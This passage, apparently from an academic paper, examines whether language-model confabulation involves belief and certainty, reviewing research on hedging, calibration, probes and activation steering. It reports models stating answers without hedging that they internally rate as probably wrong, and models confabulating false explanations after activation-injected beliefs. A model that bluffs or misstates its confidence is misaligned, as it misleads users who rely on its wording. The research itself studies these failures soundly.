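Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure of how well a model's wording matches its sampling confidence. They gave each answer two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. Confidence comes from *k* = 20 further samples:

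confidence = 1 − (number of samples that contradict the answer) / *k*

For an answer that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model states without hedging that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 further samples give other years. The answer's decisiveness is about 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so its faithfulness is 0.6. Enough hedging to lower its decisiveness to 0.7 would have raised its faithfulness to 0.9. But hedging a claim on which all the samples agree lowers faithfulness.

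A model that never hedges can still have a high average faithfulness if its samples usually agree. Yona and colleagues therefore weighted the results so that every level of confidence between 0 and 1 counted equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 average 0.5.

Researchers tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the models' decisiveness matched their confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models never expressed uncertainty and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, the best score rose to 0.70, but decisiveness and confidence were still only weakly related. Those models are now far behind the best ones, but researchers still use the measure.

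A low score shows a mismatch between two features of a model's output. It shows that the wording misrepresents the model's own confidence only if we also assume sampling faithfulness.

A model might also use hedges consistently but not as people do, for example by usually writing "perhaps" in answers on which nearly all its samples agree. Liu and Cohan (2026) allowed for this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating each model's average sampling confidence when it uses a given expression. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences with sampling confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, then "probably" stands for 0.7 in that model's output. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more expression, and tested 13 models on 11 datasets.

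The values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, differing from the model's actual sampling confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Within a dataset, the values for different expressions were close together, so a reader could often learn little about the model's confidence from whether it used "probably" or "possibly".

For 11 of the 13 models, the order of the expressions from least to most confident was similar across datasets, with an average correlation of at least 0.68. Much of that agreement came from the answers without hedges. When Liu and Cohan left those answers out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

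This gives the proposed counterpart some support, because whether a model hedges seems more informative than which hedge it chooses. But Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when they were uncertain. Without that instruction, a missing hedge may mean much less.

### Four measures in seven languages

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Alessandra Terranova, Alexandra Birch and Björn Ross compare four measures of a model's confidence: token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, a stated percentage and hedged wording. They gave 23 models multiple-choice questions in seven languages and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

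Token probabilities had the smallest error, followed by sampling confidence, hedged wording and, last, stated percentages. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five and were sometimes below 25 percent, which is too low for the best of four options. When the researchers removed the options and let some of the models answer freely, hedged wording did slightly better than token probabilities, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54. Both errors are very large, so neither measure would be a good guide to whether an invented birthday is right.

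Asking for hedges also changed the confidence that the researchers were trying to measure. The error of the token probabilities was 0.11 under the ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the model had to express its confidence in words. Asking a model to show its uncertainty may therefore produce a different level of confidence from the one behind its ordinary answers.

Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each expression could convey. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. The same degree of hedging could therefore sound confident in one language and doubtful in another, so a test for "no hedge" needs separate rules for each language.

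### Hedges in right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, looked at whether a hedge helps a reader spot an error, which comparing wording with samples does not show. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

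The models gave 75.3 percent of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so a hedge is a sign of error. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2 percent of the time.

The researchers summarised this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Farquhar and colleagues also used for semantic entropy. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

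The model hedged 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, which is enough to estimate the AUROC of hedging as a sign of error. In 100 random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the model would hedge only the wrong answer in about 22 (0.247 × 0.889) and only the right one in about 8 (0.753 × 0.111). In the other 70 it would hedge both or neither, which is a tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (22 + 35)/100, or 0.57. Sadi and colleagues also separated out emphatic answers, such as those with "definitely", and got 0.56. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, though with different models and questions.

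The share of wrong answers with no weakening word at all is lower than 75.3 percent, because the raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first, then reread the definitions and scored it again. The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from adding "I think".

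Counting unhedged errors cannot show whether the models were certain, because a certain confabulator would also be wrong without hedging. The incomplete questions are better evidence. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the full questions. But they hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent to full ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

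Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing. Some of these questions still contained enough clues for a good answer, but many did not. A person who had to guess which chief the questioner meant would usually say they were guessing. The models often guessed without hedging, so a lack of hedging is poor evidence that they were certain.

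### How training and instructions change hedging

Training can also teach a model not to hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more expressions of doubt than of certainty if they had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and more expressions of certainty if they had.

They then tested a reward model, which learns to predict human raters' preferences and supplies the scores for this kind of training. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for openings such as "I'm certain it's" and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. The human preferences it learned from were similar but much weaker. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47 percent of the texts that raters chose and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. Training can apparently turn raters' mild dislike of hedging into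 a model's strong tendency to avoid it.

Other training increases hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a model that describes images, using another language model's ratings of which descriptions were better. On one test, the trained model wrote that something "appears" to be the case 1,252 times, up from 649 before the training. Hedging also increased on the two other tests. The researchers attribute this to the style that the rating model favoured.

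Instructions affect hedging at least as much. With an ordinary prompt, the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested expressed certainty or doubt in no more than 5 percent of their answers. When the prompt asked them to, they did so in 65 percent. This fits Kim and colleagues' earlier result that most of the confabulations they found disappeared once the model was allowed to say "I don't know". A user's tone may also matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who sounded anxious.

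Developers can change the hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a language model an answer and a list of hedges that convey a chosen level of confidence, and tells it to rewrite the answer to match without changing the meaning. A reader who sees only the rewritten answer learns how confident the system's designers wanted it to sound. If they chose the level well, the new hedges may be a better guide to the truth than the original wording, but they don't show how much certainty the original model expressed.

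An unhedged answer is stronger evidence of certainty the more often the model hedges when it is uncertain. Suppose a model omits hedges 98 percent of the time when it is certain and 90 percent of the time when it is uncertain. If certainty and uncertainty were equally likely beforehand, an unhedged answer raises the probability of certainty only from 50 to 52 percent. With rates of 95 and 20 percent, it raises the probability to 83 percent. So before treating an unhedged answer as a sign of certainty, an experimenter has to show that the model being tested hedges when it is uncertain under the instructions it was given.

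### The value of a warning

Someone could reply that unhedged wording matters whatever caused it, because readers don't get the warning to check for errors that a hedge would give them. This is one of Kim and colleagues' reasons for defining confidence by wording.

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, together with the opening words of a computer's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90 percent of the answers that opened with certainty and chose to look up about 90 percent of those that opened with doubt. They also relied on nearly 90 percent of plain statements, so they treated the lack of a hedge as an expression of certainty.

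Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback on each decision. For one group, the computer was wrongly emphatic five times in the first 20 rounds and expressed its confidence appropriately in the remaining 30. The group made good decisions in only 86 percent of those later rounds. Another group saw five wrongly doubtful answers instead and later made good decisions 98 percent of the time. Wrongly emphatic answers seem to harm people's decisions for longer than wrongly doubtful ones do.

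Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar effect with puzzles. A person described a piece, and a model that could see the pieces chose one and reported that it had placed it. Another 210 people judged recordings of these exchanges. When they saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78 percent of the wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. With these changes, people accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and still accepted 74 percent of the correct ones.

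The researchers had to know which placements were wrong in order to hedge them. When they hedged according to the model's own uncertainty estimates, people trusted the hedges but made no better decisions, because the estimates were barely better than chance at identifying errors.

This study also shows how far a model's default wording can differ from the uncertainty it reports when asked. When Poelitz and colleagues asked for a probability for each piece, the models spread their probabilities more widely as the instructions became vaguer. Yet in the original exchanges, the models asked for clarification in only 3.5 to 16.7 percent of turns.

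The reply is right about risk. Purposes like NIST's depend on how the output affects readers, and a lack of hedging is a good measure of the certainty an answer conveys to them. Hirstein's condition, however, concerns the speaker's own certainty. A pamphlet with a false bus timetable also gives readers no warning, but nobody would conclude from this that the pamphlet is certain about the times.

### From assertion to belief

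Another argument from plain wording to a state of mind starts from an observation the philosopher G. E. Moore made in 1942. He pointed out that some sentences could be true but cannot sensibly be asserted, such as "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The general form is "p, but I don't believe p". Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts p implies that she believes it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied.

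If that is right, a model that asserts "Kalai was born on 3 July" without hedging implies that it believes the claim. This does not show that it does believe it. A speaker can imply a belief he does not hold, as the man with the false alibi does. The model's output may also not be an assertion. An actor who says "It is raining" on stage implies nothing about her own beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a model's output is more like her line or an ordinary statement.

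The argument also supports belief better than it supports certainty. "The shop closes at six, but I'm not certain" is a normal thing to say, while "The shop closes at six, but I don't believe it" is absurd. If a plain statement is a sign of anything in the speaker, it is a sign of belief, but the substitution treats it as a sign of certainty, which requires more than belief.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three different endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind of sentence), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". The models had to decide whether a speaker named Robin made sense when she said each sentence. Overall, the models accepted "but I don't believe that" less often than "but that's okay" and more often than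 "but it isn't", as people do. The one exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned before answering.

Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words. They also took account of what Robin was doing. In one version, her teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Adding "but I don't believe that" makes sense in this context, and the models accepted the sentence more often, by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it.

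Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the judgements came from thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations and asked the model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely each situation was. A listener who interprets a sentence by thinking about when Robin would say it should consider only those situations.

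In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot help believing that it isn't. Most of the models judged that she would say it was not safe, and many also judged that she would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". These judgments follow a rule that people should assert only what they believe. But when the models were given that sentence as something Robin had said, they treated this situation as a plausible explanation for it.

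With reasoning switched on, models from different families accepted 27 to 58 percent of the situations that their own answers about Robin's speech had ruled out. In their written reasoning, models often cited a rule about such sentences, and Claude Haiku and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that such sentences are odd, but do not work this out from what a speaker must believe before asserting something.

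Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the study left out the largest commercial models. It did not ask people the questions about Robin's 12 situations, so it is unclear how consistent a human listener would be. It also tested how models interpret someone else's statements, which leaves open what underlies their own. Still, the study suggests that if a model never says "Kalai was born on 3 July, but I don't believe it", this is no evidence that it believes the date, because the model may have learned that such sentences are odd.

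An experimenter could test this better by asking for Kalai's birthday in one conversation and the probability that Kalai was born on 3 July in another. A model that flatly asserted that date and then gave it a 10 percent chance would have expressed something close to Moore's sentence, which it has learned to avoid writing outright.

### One measurement for two conditions

In the substitution, agreement between answers is the counterpart of belief, but Yona and colleagues, Liu and Cohan, and Terranova and colleagues all use such agreement to measure confidence. The same ten answers could therefore count as evidence for Hirstein's second condition, belief, or for his sixth, confidence.

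This is no problem for someone who defines belief as a credence above some threshold, because belief and confidence then lie on a single scale. But Hirstein's list treats them as separate, and a measure of agreement alone cannot distinguish the person who phones the shop to check its closing time from someone who would never think of phoning.

Consistency and lack of hedging may also increase together for reasons unrelated to belief, because a single stage of training could produce both. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's output probabilities became steadily more concentrated on a few tokens during reinforcement learning, which usually makes its samples agree more often. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of training is also associated with fewer expressions of doubt.

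Such training does not necessarily make agreement a better sign of truth. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that had further training on human preferences, using 200 questions per task. Sampling confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 for the first model and 0.50, which is chance, for the second. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions generally improved this separation, though it made calibration worse. The effect probably depends on the training method and the questions.

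If consistency and lack of hedging tend to occur together, finding both is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 60 percent of a model's wrong answers are consistent and 75 percent are unhedged. If the features were independent, 45 percent of the wrong answers would have both. If they had a common cause, the figure could be as high as 60 percent, and checking for hedging would then add almost nothing to checking for consistency. Sadi and colleagues planned to repeat their questions, which would have shown how often unhedged errors were also consistent, but they did not run that part of the study.

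An experimenter could get more independent evidence of a model's confidence from what it does. Hirstein's example suggests a test in which the model has a search tool, with a small penalty for using it and a larger one for a wrong answer. The experimenter would then see whether the model checks the date. A model that always answers "3 July" but accepts the small penalty to look it up would resemble the person who phones the shop.

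### Verdicts on the same answers

An example shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose an experimenter asks a model for Kalai's birthday ten times, in several wordings, and every answer is wrong and has no proper basis. Suppose also that no tested condition produces the right date, so Kim and colleagues would not call the error a semantic illusion. The answers may be identical or all different, and hedged or unhedged.

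| Ten wrong answers | Substituted test: consistent and unhedged | Farquhar and colleagues: wrong and arbitrary | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 July" every time | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| "I'm not sure, maybe 3 July" every time | Not a confabulation | Not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
| Ten different dates, all unhedged | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
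| Ten different dates, all with "I'm not sure, maybe" | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

No set of answers counts as a confabulation under all three definitions. A model that repeats "3 July" without hedging meets the substituted test but not the definition based on variation, and the reverse is true of a model that gives ten different dates without hedging. Kim and colleagues give both the same label because their definition requires only that the answers be wrong and unhedged. Hedging makes no difference under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, as long as "maybe 3 July" still counts as a claim.

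Real answers are often mixed. If the model answers "3 July" nine times without hedging and adds "I'm not sure" once, Kim and colleagues' label changes to expressed uncertainty, because a single admission is enough. Under the substituted test, the result depends on how many hedges the experimenter allows.

The verdicts also depend on the model's style. Suppose a model always answers "3 July". If its developer trained it to begin every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe", it would move from the top row of the table to the row below. Two of the three verdicts would change, although the model would still give the same date every time.

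## What a model's internal states add to the behavioural evidence

A model's wording can change while its answers stay the same, so researchers with access to its internal workings can look there for further evidence. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers can read the activations to find out what information they contain, or change them to see how they affect the answer.

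### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a probe for truth. A researcher runs the model on sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and records the activations from one layer. She labels each set of activations "true" or "false" and trains the probe to predict the labels. She then tests it on sentences not used in training. The probe receives only the activations, so if it does well, they must contain something that correlates with the labels.

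A simple probe computes

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5. Activations of 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while activations of 0.5 and 1.5 give a total of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22. Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer, so a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in its training sentences.

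A probe can pass the test on new sentences and still detect something other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy fell even though they had also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

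Adding negations to a probe's training set is easy, but other properties that overlap with truth are harder to separate from it. Researchers need to know the correct labels, so they use settled facts, most of which are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected what most people believe would do well on capital cities but label a popular myth as true. Checking for coherence would not reveal this problem, because what most people believe is also fairly coherent. The same doubt applies to the belief-stability scores that Dies and colleagues computed with probes.

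### Changing activations

Even a probe that detected truth perfectly would not show that the model used the information. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the change and α sets its strength. If v is the direction the probe uses, the probe's prediction will change automatically, so the informative result is a change in what the model writes. Researchers also test random directions, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

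In 2025, Anthropic used both approaches to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, sometimes declines to answer and sometimes invents an answer. Its researchers looked for features, patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features was active by default when a user asked a question, and made Claude more likely to decline. Features for familiar people and topics suppressed that group. Claude therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, Claude named a sport for Batkin.

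The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active and suppressed the tendency to decline. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined. Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and responded as if it also knew his papers.

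The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

### Declining and inventing in small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations before it writes its first word show that it is about to decline or invent an answer. The 784 questions covered science, history, culture and cinema. Some had well-known answers, some had obscure ones, and 488 concerned events after the models' training data was supposed to end. Kazei counted any wrong answer that was not a refusal as a confabulation. The models answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, so the experiment did not measure whether they would give consistent answers if asked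 again.

Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. A classifier that always predicted a wrong answer would therefore have correctly classified about 73 percent of the refusals and confabulations. As a stronger baseline, Kazei trained other classifiers on the questions alone, using features such as their words, length and any year they mentioned. The probe beat the best of these by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point margin for Llama 3.2 3B could be due to chance, but Llama's activations predicted refusals much better on two other sets of questions.

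Comparing a probe with classifiers based on the questions matters because the probe can appear to detect a model's self-knowledge when it is only detecting that a question mentions 2025. For Qwen, a probe that predicted whether the answer would be correct beat the question-based classifiers by only 2.4 points. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. Kazei suggests that the difference may come from Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly.

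Kazei then changed Qwen's activations along the direction that separated refusals from wrong answers. Qwen's refusals nearly always opened with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei pushed 30 wrong answers towards refusal, 97 percent of the new responses opened in a similar way, but only 30 percent were refusals. In the rest, Qwen still answered the question. Making Qwen start with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect.

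Pushing 30 refusals the other way turned 77 percent of them into wrong answers, so Qwen had generally not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. Of 30 correct answers pushed in that direction, 93 percent stayed correct. The direction seems to control how Qwen opens its reply and to have little effect on which facts it can produce.

It is also doubtful that Qwen declined because it detected that it lacked the answer. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got 102 of them wrong, and all its refusals were on questions about recent events. Among those questions, the probe still beat the question-based classifiers by 9.6 points, so the refusals depended on more than an obvious cue such as the year. But the probe detected that Qwen was about to decline, and it could have done so even if Qwen's internal states contained no sign of ignorance when it confabulated.

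Kazei found several features that marked refusals and none that marked confabulations in general, although the search covered only one layer and an imperfect set of features. Qwen seems to try to answer by default, whereas Claude declined by default, so a mechanism found in one model may not explain another model's confabulations.

### Errors that resemble recall

A model's internal states may reveal its ignorance for some kinds of error but not others. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because its training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. It makes a different kind of error if it names a city for Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing.

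To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as based on an association with the name. By this test, 1,406 of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors were based on such an association.

Probes distinguished the unassociated errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69 for the associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, and are a poor indicator of whether the result is true.

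Someone who thinks models have beliefs could reply that if the model believed Obama was born in Chicago, we would expect the same result, because its activations would look much as they do when it gives a correct answer. To decide between these explanations, researchers could run the probe on claims that the model has often encountered but can identify as false, such as the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The probe should give the myth a similar score to a fact if it detects recall, but not if it detects belief.

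The associated errors are also the most likely to pass a consistency test, because the model concentrated its probability on a few answers for them, as it did for correct answers. It spread its probability more widely for the unassociated errors. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays look more like unassociated errors. If so, the consistent errors are the better candidates for belief and the least likely to come with an internal sign that they are wrong.

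### Hirstein's fourth condition

The proposed substitution includes nothing that corresponds to Hirstein's fourth condition, that a person who confabulates does not know her claim is ill-grounded. An internal sign of ignorance could therefore add evidence that consistency and hedging do not provide.

A successful probe shows that a model carries a signal that predicts its errors, but a further experiment has to show whether the model uses that signal. The researcher is like a doctor monitoring a man whose pulse rises slightly whenever he makes up an answer. The doctor could predict the man's errors, but the man might not notice the change in his pulse, and he would then still not know that his answers were ill-grounded.

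Cheang and colleagues found that training can teach a model to use such a signal. After they trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions on which it made unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new cases of this kind, but also 29.5 percent of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 percent of new ones. The first result does not show that the original model knew its answers were ill-grounded, because it may not have been using the signal before training.

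The best evidence that models already use such a signal comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers and calculated its confidence from its token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option, and GPT-4o abstained 56.6 percent of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic.

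To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model normally abstained on 28.2 percent of questions, but this rose to 66.5 percent when they pushed its activations towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 percent when they pushed towards high confidence. However, the change may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself, because they chose the direction of the push by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which the preference was weak. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

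Whether a model acts on its confidence also depends on how the instructions are worded. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. With a paraphrase, it abstained on every question when the threshold was 100 percent. An experimenter who tried only the first wording might have concluded that Gemma could not act on its confidence.

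A model can use a signal without knowing that a claim is ill-grounded, just as a car that cuts its engine when the oil pressure drops uses a signal of a fault without knowing anything. The signal may also be about something other than the grounds for a particular claim, which are what Hirstein's condition concerns. Gemma's activations separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so its confidence was a poor guide to its errors. A feature for an unfamiliar name concerns the person in the question.

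One of the team's measures comes closer to that. They showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right. These ratings helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the team accounted for its token probabilities. Suppose a model rates its answer as probably wrong and abstains when it can, but otherwise gives the answer without hedging. It resembles the student who bluffs in an exam. On a theory that allows models to have knowledge, it probably fails the fourth condition, because it has some grasp that its answer lacks a proper basis. Many of the confabulations that disappeared when Kim and colleagues allowed models to decline may be of this kind.

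The Karpathy case fits the fourth condition better. The features for known answers suppressed the tendency to decline, so the mechanism that should have stopped Claude responded as it would to a question Claude could answer. The associated errors also fit this condition, because researchers found little in the activations to distinguish them from recalled facts.

How we judge the cases in between depends on how we state the condition. A reliable internal warning might support a justified belief that an answer is ill-grounded without amounting to knowledge, so Bernecker's stricter version would exclude more models than Hirstein's.

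### Injected beliefs about a request

Researchers can also change activations to give a model a false belief, or at least something like one. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) did this with six models that write out their reasoning before answering. After the change, the models behaved as if the user had asked about a different topic. For example, when the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone, a model reasoned about a quark and wrote a haiku about that instead.

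When the models had to quote the user's request, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic pairs. Four of the models also wrote on the injected topic in 95 of 96 haikus. One intervention therefore affected the models' reasoning, reports and answers, which is closer to what a functionalist expects of a belief than anything in Block's lookup table.

However, the models responded badly to evidence. When a warning in the prompt named the topic the user had really asked for, only 3 percent of the haikus were about that topic alone. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes explained the conflict as a mistake or a change of mind by the user. The models' reports also sometimes disagreed with their actions. In 90 cases with a warning, the request that the model quoted mentioned the true topic, but in 83 of them the haiku did not follow it.

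Ou then injected three instructions into one of the models: to write in French, to write a sonnet when asked for a haiku, and not to write a haiku at all. Asking "Are you sure that's what I asked?" did not help. When the user stated the real request, the model followed it, but in its written reasoning it still treated the injected instruction as an earlier request from the user. We would conclude from the final output that the model no longer had the false belief, but from the reasoning that it still did.

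Both could be right, since the output may reflect what the model thinks the user wants now, and the reasoning may reflect what it thinks the user wanted before. In the same way, a waiter who misheard an order may bring the correct dish after the customer complains and still think that she changed her mind. The evidence is limited, since Ou reports only one response for each combination of instruction and challenge.

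The written reasoning can't settle the disagreement by itself, because it may not show what is going on inside the model. It is also output, which the model produces one token at a time, and in this experiment it gave false explanations for the conflict. It may have mentioned the injected instruction after the correction only because the model was continuing from its earlier replies. The experiment therefore shows two kinds of behaviour that disagree, and deciding which is the better guide to a belief requires further evidence.

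Activations can mislead as well. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In an altered 7-billion-parameter model, attention to the true topic was two to three times as strong as normal, but blocking that attention did not change the model's haikus. The same block made the unaltered model lose the topic completely. Someone who only read the activations might have concluded that the altered model was working on the right task.

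### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot identify beliefs without a careful study of behaviour. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may privately doubt that her client is innocent but accept it when she plans the case.

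An accepted claim can guide what someone does, fit with her other claims and come up in many subjects, so an internal state that does all this could be either a belief or an acceptance. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. To tell which one a model has, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the model responds. Friedman and Duede doubt that present probes can make such a fine distinction, and say that even designing suitable training data would be a research project.

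They also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In studies of models trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by which player they belonged to. A probe for "true" could similarly miss a distinction that matters more to how the model works.

Representationalists, who hold that belief requires a suitable internal state, can accept much of this. Herrmann and Levinstein call a state belief-like only if the model uses it in producing its output. They agree that beliefs should guide behaviour but doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs, partly because the usual ways of getting people to report their beliefs honestly depend on rewards.

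For example, an experimenter can ask a person to report her credence x in a claim, and offer to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.7, she expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain, so she has a reason to be honest. A model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and change a model's activations exactly, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

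The point about limited behaviour was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Researchers can study many more decisions now that models use tools and carry out long tasks, and Smolin and Wilder's results show that some of those decisions fit together well. But better behavioural evidence does not answer Block's objection, because two systems can behave alike even if only one has a state with the causal role of a belief.

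The strongest experiments combine internal and behavioural evidence, because researchers learn nothing from changing an activation unless they also observe what the model does. Suppose a model always gives 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, and researchers find an internal state that seems to represent the date. They could check whether the state stays the same when a wrong answer has worse consequences, and whether it changes when the model receives good evidence for another date. They could also alter the state and ask for Kalai's star sign. If the star sign changed along with the date, the state would be functioning partly as a belief.

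## What the comparison with human patients can support

Doctors judge whether a patient believes her story by what she does and how she talks about it, without first looking for an internal state with the right content. If that evidence is enough for patients, it may seem unfair to require more for a language model.

### How clinicians judge belief and certainty

Psychiatrists usually know too little about what causes confabulation to define it by its causes, so they rely on surface features, as Bortolotti explains in *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis. Delusions and Confabulations*. The patient gives an inaccurate or poorly supported account, seems to believe it, and keeps to it when given evidence against it.

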